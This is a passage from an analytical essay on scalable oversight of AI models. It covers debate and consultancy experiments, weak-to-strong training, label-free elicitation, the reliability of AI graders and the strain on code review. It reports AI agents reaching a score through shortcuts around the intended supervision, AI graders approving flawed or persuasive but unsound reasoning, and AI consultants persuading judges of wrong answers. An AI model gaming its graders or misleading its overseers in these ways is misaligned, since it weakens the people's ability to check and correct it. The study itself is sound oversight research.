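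For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% that participants scored. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the stories. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and search the story for it, so some of the gain probably came from real checking.

### Specialist questions and confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions they expected people without specialist training to find difficult. The questions covered medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's initial answer was right 75% of the time.

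In their first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, questioned an AI model about them and then gave final answers. Participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer.

Even so, they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each person saw one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. They therefore rejected about 38% of the wrong answers and accepted about 62%. The overall score implies that they accepted about 82% of the right answers, which is about 20 points higher.

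Good judging accounts for only part of that margin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation despite its earlier mistake. In another 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies. People would have fewer such chances to find the right answer if the model made the same mistake consistently.

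Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The improvement was clear only on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong, which matter most for catching errors.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and earned $17.50 per question. For each question, they recorded how likely they thought each option was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

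One question was which of two Lojban sentences best translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained that the key word meant "cry" in one sentence and "scream" in the other, and the list of suggestions included looking up both words. Experts thought only about 40% of the other suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Agreeing with GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%.

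Reading GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, and doing their own research made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true claims, and verifying each one may have made the conclusion seem more reliable. The pattern remained in the later part of the experiment, when participants could earn $15 for each correct answer.

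Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also scored 73%. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing an AI answer does harm, but seeing one did not help much.

Those ten people also found these questions easier than outsiders found GPQA's. They scored 73% on two-option questions, which means they found about 46% of the answers after correcting for guessing, compared with roughly 12% for GPQA's outsiders. Many participants were therefore judging answers to questions they could have worked out themselves, and they still did no better than someone who always agreed with the AI.

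A supervisor might do better by answering the question first and then comparing answers. If people's mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, someone who scored 73% alone would disagree with 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones, a margin of 46 points. The real margin would be smaller, because people and models often find the same questions hard. In earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried.

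### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The strongest results come from experiments in which the judge lacked access to a text rather than specialist training. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked two-option questions about science fiction stories, with the set-up the New York University group used before GPQA.

The debaters were human, most of them from the university's debate team. Software marked their quotations from the story as genuine. In the consultancy condition, one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong in half the cases. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Debates were about a third shorter, and the judge saw 3.5% of the story on average.

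Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended with a wrong decision, the judge did not get the consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have a reason to quote.

In 46% of the debates that failed, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other. Better debaters and a minimum number of rounds might prevent many of these mistakes, though better debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers.

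When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were correct 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

Khan and colleagues used similar questions with more persuasive AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions, and another model picked the one it rated most persuasive to the judge. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve their scores.

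In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were. More persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate when two equally capable models debated each other, but less accurate when a single model argued alone as a consultant. This matters for training because a model rewarded for convincing a judge will become more persuasive.

Debate judges could also tell, to some extent, when they were likely to be right. When Khan and colleagues counted only decisions made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. A developer could use the confident decisions as labels and send the remaining questions to experts.

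Ordinary supervision looks more like consultancy than debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model argues for a wrong answer half the time. Real models are right far more often, so people who trust them will usually score better than the consultancy judges' 74%, but they won't necessarily catch more of the errors.

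Even the 88% accuracy that judges reached with debate would not justify overruling a model that is right 95% of the time. If judges were equally accurate whether the model was right or wrong, they would reject 88% of its wrong answers and 12% of its right ones, and only about 28% of the answers they rejected would be wrong. Debate would still be an excellent way to choose which answers an expert should recheck.

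These results may not carry over from hidden texts to specialist subjects. A judge who has not read a story can still understand a sentence from it, so a debater can often supply the missing knowledge with a quotation. A physicist who reads a genuine quotation from a chemistry textbook may still not know whether its rule applies to a particular reaction. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without verification, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

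### Debates without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people without the hidden text used in earlier experiments. Participants judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, they had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely abandoned exploratory research.

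Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
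| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 switched to the wrong one. Consultancy made people considerably more confident but no more accurate. Online research similarly made people more confident in wrong answers in the freelancers' experiment.

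These results support debate, but less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The significant result is the improvement within the debate group, not a direct comparison with consultancy. The final scores favour debate by about 9 points, with a statistical error of about 8. The changes in score favour it more clearly, by about 19 points with an error of about 9, but the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Its final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

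The questions were also below expert level. They were difficult because they involved unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having specialists verify them.

Combining several people's judgements improved accuracy more than having them talk. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and combined their votes, giving more weight to confident people. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed a debate together, their confidence rose again but their accuracy did not.

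Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

The debate evidence closest to GPQA's original purpose also comes from studies with AI judges. An earlier paper by Zachary Kenton's group, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), included GPQA among its tasks. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the weak judge answer the question directly, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On tasks without a hidden text, such as GPQA, Carro and colleagues summarise the benefit as small, and say that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

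That comparison matters because a judge can do better with debate than with consultancy and still gain nothing from either. In consultancy, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge might do better by ignoring it. Recchia and colleagues consider it more realistic to have the AI argue for the answer it would choose itself, which makes a harder test for an oversight method. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten that arrangement.

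The table compares acceptance margins across the experiments with human judges. Specialist questions and unfamiliar science come first, followed by hidden texts.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Help | Accuracy | Acceptance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Specialist knowledge | Conversation with an AI that was right 75% of the time | 71% | About 20 points |
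| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 49% | About zero |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of unfamiliar science | Debate | 58% | 15 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The text | Consultancy | 74% | 48 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The text | Debate | 84% | 68 points |
| Khan and colleagues | The text | Consultancy | 78% | 56 points |
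| Khan and colleagues | The text | Debate | 88% | 76 points |

Premise 3 is false as a general rule, because judges who could not read a story still chose the right answer most of the time. It is much closer to true for specialist questions, where people's margins were small and positive at best. None of these human experiments used questions as hard for outsiders as GPQA's, and the margins are only roughly comparable because the experiments differed in participants, time and debaters. A physicist reading a model's answer to a chemistry question would probably catch some errors, but is unlikely to reach the 88% accuracy that judges reached with quotations from a story.

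### Labels from specialists who can only rule out an option

Specialists can also provide useful labels without judging a whole answer. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such statements alone.

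Suppose each question has *K* options, and for each one a specialist has ruled out a wrong option. Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *r* the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option. The model is wrong with probability 1 − *A*, and its answer is then one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. If the ruled-out option is drawn evenly from those, the two match with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

*r* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*.

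For example, if a model picks the ruled-out option on 5 of 300 four-option questions, *r* is about 1.7%, and someone who knows none of the right answers can estimate the model's accuracy as 1 − 3 × 5/300 = 95%.

The estimate is less precise than one from a full answer key. In this example, its statistical error is about 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 for 300 ordinary labels. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many ruled-out options, which is about three times as many for a model with 95% accuracy and five times for one with 50%.

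The formula needs the even draw to estimate accuracy correctly. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and all its errors fall on the most tempting wrong option. The formula gives an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 40% if specialists always rule out that option, and 100% if they always rule out a different wrong option, because the model never picks it.

Yin and colleagues therefore pick a specialist at random for every question, so that specialists cannot choose which option to reject. Each specialist is responsible for one option and is asked only whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the full answer is known; otherwise one option is ruled out, and every wrong option is equally likely to be the one.

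Specialists' own mistakes also have a large effect, because the formula multiplies *r*, and any error in it, by *K* − 1. If 2% of the ruled-out options were correct, a model with 95% accuracy would appear to have about 89%.

This method suits medical diagnosis, where different specialists can be responsible for different diseases, but it does not suit many GPQA questions. If the four options are different numbers of isomers, the same chemist would be responsible for all of them. A physicist might rule out one number by a symmetry argument, but the argument would determine which one, so the options would not all have an equal chance of being picked. GPQA's non-experts may well have ruled out wrong options on questions they could not answer, but not in a way that fits this formula.

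When a question has four options, correctly ruling one out never rejects a right answer and rejects one wrong answer in three, so the acceptance margin is 33 points. Where the method works, it can also guide training. Yin and colleagues used the estimated accuracy to direct an automated search for better AI agent designs, and the agents' performance improved.

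## Where the training signal for current models comes from

Premise 4 is that the people or programs supplying training signals are no better than GPQA's validators. Premise 5 is that the benchmark questions resemble training tasks. It is difficult for both to be true at once, because a training task that closely resembles a GPQA question comes with a stored answer, so nobody has to judge the model's work. The tasks that do need a judge, such as advising a customer or drafting a report, are mostly quite different from GPQA questions.

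There are exceptions. A user might ask a model a hard chemistry question that has no stored answer, and a labeller who knows no chemistry might have to choose between two replies. The case for using debate in training depends largely on how common such tasks are.

### Who and what supplies the signal

Developers publish little about how much each source contributes to a finished model, but some of their papers describe parts of the process. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They first trained a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs a labeller would prefer, on 5,000 pairs of outputs. In one version, the labels came from the people who label data for Anthropic's commercial models. The assistant then learned from the reward model's scores for 250,000 attempts at mathematics,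 coding and instruction-following tasks, which is fifty attempts for every pair that people had labelled.

Those labellers can be experienced. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, who reported a median of five years' Python programming experience. They could run the code they were reviewing, consult manuals and decline a task, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. At that pace, reviewing 250,000 attempts would take more than 100 years of full-time work, while reviewing both outputs in 5,000 pairs would take about four years.

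Developers also hire specialists to write questions with checkable answers, and to write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain and which mistakes lose marks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI turns expert judgement into an automated grader.

1. Senior specialists assess real model outputs and explain their reasoning.
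2. A small group turns those explanations into written standards.
3. Other specialists apply the standards to a set of outputs, and a senior specialist settles disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the specialists' labels.

The resulting judge's verdicts on whether news answers were neutral scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. This is the company's test of its own method for evaluating finished models, but a developer could use the same kind of grader to score attempts during training.

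| Source of the signal | Is the 34% scored by GPQA's non-experts a fair guide? |
|---|---|
| General raters | For specialist questions, it is probably too generous, since most of GPQA's non-experts had graduate training in a science. For everyday requests, it is irrelevant. |
| Specialists who judge answers | No. The 65% scored by GPQA's experts is closer, though a specialist outside their own subfield may do worse. |
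| Specialists who write questions or rubrics | No. Like GPQA's question writers, they can start from what they know. |
| Verifiable rewards | No. Nobody judges the answer. |
| AI graders | No. Current models answer GPQA questions far better than the non-experts did, but they have weaknesses of their own as graders. |

Premise 4 is therefore plausible only for general raters working on specialist questions. The contractors who reviewed OpenAI's code were an intermediate case, because they knew the programming language but sometimes didn't know the software library.

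### What a reward for the right answer leaves unchecked

When a question has a stored answer, all the human judgement comes before training, when somebody writes the question and its answer. During training, a program only compares the model's answers with the stored one, so the question can be far too hard for any labeller, as long as its writer could establish the answer.

If the answer key is wrong in an unusual way, none of the model's attempts will match it, so they all get the same reward. Many training methods compare each attempt with the others on the same question, so the model learns nothing from the question when the rewards are equal. A key that contains a common mistake does more harm, because some attempts will make the same mistake and earn a reward for it.

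The program also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer by chance. Suppose a model solves a question properly in 20% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. On a four-option question, another 20% of attempts are rewarded for lucky guesses (0.8 × 0.25), so half of the rewarded attempts contain no valid argument. If the answer is instead a large number that a guess would get right 1% of the time, lucky guesses make up only about 4% of the rewarded attempts. GPQA's four-option format would therefore be a poor choice for training, even though its questions are good.

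Scores can also rise because a system has found a way around the task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a research problem with a numerical score. One part of the problem was to train a model to tell right solutions to mathematics problems from wrong ones. The agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, which let them label solutions without using the supervision they were supposed to study. On the coding part, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns from the data.

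Better questions and tests can reduce both weaknesses. The bigger limitation is coverage. Wen, Ankner and colleagues note that verifiable rewards are unavailable for most tasks, so the people or models that score those tasks have to judge answers well without a verifiable answer to check against.

### How a model can become better than its labellers

A labeller who is often wrong can still help train a model that is usually right. Suppose fifteen people each choose between two answers, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 79% of the time. With 101 such people, it will be right about 98% of the time.

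A model in training rarely sees fifteen labels for one question, but it can average out labellers' mistakes across questions in a similar way. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them, but the rule "choose the correct answer" predicts the labels better than chance on every question. A model that already has some grasp of what is correct can learn that rule and ignore much of the noise.

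Majority voting fails when labellers make the same mistakes, so shared errors matter more for oversight than how often each labeller is wrong. Suppose a tempting error fools everybody on 30% of questions, and on the other 70% each person is right about 86% of the time. Each labeller is right about 60% of the time overall. The majority of fifteen labellers is right on about 70% of questions, and adding more labellers cannot raise that above 70%. A model trained on these labels may also learn to produce the tempting error, because the error follows a predictable pattern.

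Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested at OpenAI whether a strong model could outgrow a poor supervisor. They used a weak model in place of the human labeller, trained a strong model on its labels, and compared the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels. They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

*gap recovered* = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

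where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. That rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training objective to encourage confident predictions, which makes it easier for GPT-4 to disagree with a bad label. GPT-4 likely did better than the weaker model because it had already learned much of what it needed in earlier training, and even poor labels were enough to indicate which task to do.

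The results were much worse for reward modelling, where the student predicted which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Human labels enter RLHF at this step, so the method worked least well where an assistant's developer would most need it. Burns and colleagues also warned that their set-up might be too easy. GPT-4 had read a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, but a future superhuman model would have no such examples. Such a model might also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's.

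*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the original method recovers a steadily smaller share of the gap as the supervisor falls further behind the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes training a separate predictor to decide which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust. Students trained on the filtered labels did as well as those trained on correct labels, and sometimes better, in tests of knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. But the predictor uses the weak model's internal activations, and a developer cannot get these from a human labeller.

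Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a strong result on small models that did not clearly carry over to production training. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%, though they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough, so a better version might still work.

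### Training without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues went further by removing the labeller. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. Given the statements "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "honesty is more harmless than lying", the labels must differ, because the statements cannot both be true. The method then prioritises labels that the model could predict from its labels for other statements, such as one comparing honest code with code that cheats its tests. This favours a single consistent idea of harmlessness over a random mixture.

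On grade-school mathematics solutions, a model trained this way reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. When judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on crowdsourced labels. It most clearly surpassed people at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, reaching about 80% without using human annotators' labels, while the annotators themselves reached 60%.

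In the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant trained without human labels scored about the same on average as the one trained with them. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, where Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's human labels were especially good. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't establish that people would find the two assistants equally good.

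The method can draw out only ideas that the model already has. When the researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing. Somebody also has to check that it found the intended idea. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several similar methods on less convenient data. In one test, a note said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a problem, and methods could pick up on the agreement instead of the correctness. In another, nearly all the training examples were safe computer commands, as they would be in practice, and the method had to learn to recognise malicious ones. None of these methods reliably did well on any of the paper's three challenges. Nor did methods that train on easy questions with known answers, in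 the hope that the training carries over to hard ones.

A model can become more accurate than its labellers, which undermines any simple argument that training must stall at human level. But someone still needs to notice when the model has learned the wrong thing.

### Paid reviewers and AI critics

OpenAI's 2024 study compared real labellers with an AI model. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors then reviewed the code, as did CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, without knowing who had written each critique.

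The choice of bugs probably did not favour the AI critics. Contractors inserting a bug were supposed to check that an AI critic missed it at least once in three tries, but there was no similar check for human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They also thought some people could surely beat the model.

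CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless". Most of that data was not code. This is some of the best public evidence that labellers were missing errors in real training data well before models reached their current scores on GPQA. As in the FrontierMath audit, though, the people who missed the errors might still have recognised them once shown. AI critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than CriticGPT did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

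In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI on tasks chosen to be difficult for both, such as checking facts, spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Groups of three people, voting without help, were almost as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (62.5% against 65.3%). The researchers had excluded tasks on which models scored 70% or more in a screening test, so neither figure describes oversight in general.

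On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A hypothetical judge who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, but the automatic rules that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two. Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had more success with fact-checking, where using the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and people's was more accurate than relying on either alone.

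Help from a model can also make people's mistakes more like the model's. In one of Shi and colleagues' conditions, people chose from up to three answers that Sonnet rated most likely. Their overall accuracy barely changed, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, while accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The study did not separate the effect of the help from other differences between the conditions. Still, the drop fits Bridgers and colleagues' finding that people relied too much on an AI that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but less so on one that showed only search results and evidence.

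### How reliable AI graders are

An AI grader can replace labellers only if it rejects bad work that looks good. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this on proofs from university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

Several judges were too generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs up to 0.18 too high on average, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof the experts passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of those they failed (22.5 of every 32.3). Its acceptance margin, the difference between these two pass rates, was therefore at most about 30 points.

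Training against such a judge would give most bad proofs the same reward as good ones. A judge that overrates every proof by the same amount would do less damage, because training depends on differences between scores. But Gonzalez and colleagues found that models sometimes rewarded persuasive but logically unsound language, and a model in training could learn to write more of it. Both judges are now well behind the best models, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

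More recent models still have the related problem of missing flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer. They removed a step, shuffled the steps, left out a necessary fact or replaced the argument with a circular one. The nine models they tested solved the original problems at least 94.7% of the time, but GPT-5 recognised the damaged solutions as flawed only 51.6% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, did so 83.4% of the time.

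The models often solved the problem themselves and then approved a solution because its answer matched theirs. In one example, a student's solution to a problem about cars and trucks consisted of invented principles and the claim that the answer was 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. Sun and colleagues think this tendency comes from training that rewards right answers without checking the reasoning. Models trained specifically to check each step had similar trouble.

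On easier problems from the same collection, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and recognised 74.5% of the damaged solutions. They were nearly as good at checking as at solving, though worse than Claude Fable 5 at both. They were close to chance at noticing a missing step, but that kind of damage is debatable, because a reader who can easily fill in the step may reasonably not count its absence as a flaw.

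Using several AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), correlated errors can leave a panel of nine AI judges with the value of about two independent votes. In the standard formula, *n* votes whose errors all have correlation *c* are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two if *c* is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth only 2.3. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, but 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. On those tasks, a developer with one AI grader would learn more by adding people than by adding the other model.

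A second model can still help flag wrong answers with little compute. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how unlikely one small model's answers were according to another. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the second model rated the wrong one less likely 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty identified the wrong answer only 59% of the time. The second model did not have to be more capable for this to work, but a 73% success rate is good enough only for choosing which answers to check more carefully.

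High exam scores do not guarantee that a model can apply a specialist's standards. In Tseng, Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine only 68–69% of the time. Letting models reason at length made little difference. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between passing an exam and applying long written guidelines matters for any grader that works from a rubric.

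### Long, open-ended work

Developers increasingly train models to do work that takes hours and has no single right answer. Benchmarks are a poor guide to how well models do this work, partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) therefore tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. In October, the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

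The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor graders of such work.

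These results count against premise 5. The same models answer nearly every GPQA question correctly, yet graders could still see what was wrong with their work on these tasks. Unlike many labellers, the graders do these tasks for a living and know what good work looks like. The results also leave out any flaws the graders missed. They show that specialists could still supervise the best models on their own kind of work in late 2026, at least when they had time to grade it by hand.

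Supervisors often lack time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

If a developer went from 100 changes to 180, which matches one of the study's estimates, people would have reviewed about 122 of them, up from 89, and about 58 would have had no human review, up from 11. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from a first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for their size and author.

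The number of changes that developers later had to undo grew more slowly than the total number of changes, so the lack of review did not cause an obvious rise in failures. That is reassuring about the code, but the measure misses flaws that nobody has noticed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported pressure to review faster and said that the volume of AI-written code led to shallow or missed reviews. They could no longer save time by trusting a colleague's record, because they did not know how closely the colleague had checked the code. One said every change now needs scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code."

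Both studies concern code that companies use, not labels for training. But a labeller who must judge a long piece of software faces the same shortage of time, and Bodkin and colleagues expected this problem to arise before any gap in specialist knowledge.

### Whether training needs debate yet

Rohin Shah thought in December 2025 that people could still follow and judge most of what models produced. The evidence on how developers train models supports this view more strongly than one would expect from benchmark scores. The hardest questions in training usually come with answers, models can learn correctly despite their labellers' random mistakes, and Epoch AI's staff could still find faults in the best models' work.

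Developers can also afford specialists for the part of training that depends on human labels. At the rate GPQA paid its experts, spending 15 minutes on each output in 5,000 pairs would cost about $250,000. Developers would have to repeat some of this labeling as the model changed, and longer outputs would take more time. Even so, if general raters lack specialist knowledge, it makes sense to hire specialists before building a debate system.

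The argument for debate starts with the fact that most tasks have no verifiable reward. OpenAI's experienced contractors missed errors in training data as early as 2024. AI graders can approve bad reasoning, and training is likely to teach models to exploit this. Methods that need no labels have not worked reliably on realistic data. If models soon produce work that specialists cannot judge either, hiring more specialists won't help, and a developer that waits until then to test other methods may have none ready.

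The computing cost of debate is probably not the main obstacle. If two debaters each wrote three speeches about each of the 250,000 attempts in Anthropic's experiment, they would write 1.5 million speeches. At nine cents a speech, the cost of a long GPQA answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the total would be $135,000. Commercial training runs are larger and long reports would need longer speeches, but the price per attempt is low compared with the cost of a specialist's time. It is harder to predict how much work it would take to train good debaters and find out whether the judge's decisions are actually better, or how much the debates would slow down the training run.

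Simpler help than debate could capture much of its benefit. The errors CriticGPT found suggest that labellers mostly needed to be shown where to look, which a single critic can do. A debate adds an opponent who can answer the critic, which should help most when the critic invents errors or the judge cannot tell whether an objection is serious. On specialist questions, the experiments with human judges have so far found only modest gains from debate.

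The public evidence therefore supports giving labellers some help now, but it does not yet show that training needs debate in particular. A useful test would compare four ways of labelling outputs from a real training run: general raters, specialists, specialists with a critic, and judges with a debate. Each would get the same budget, and a panel of leading experts would check a sample afterwards. If debate exposed serious errors that the specialists with a critic missed, its extra cost would be easy to justify.
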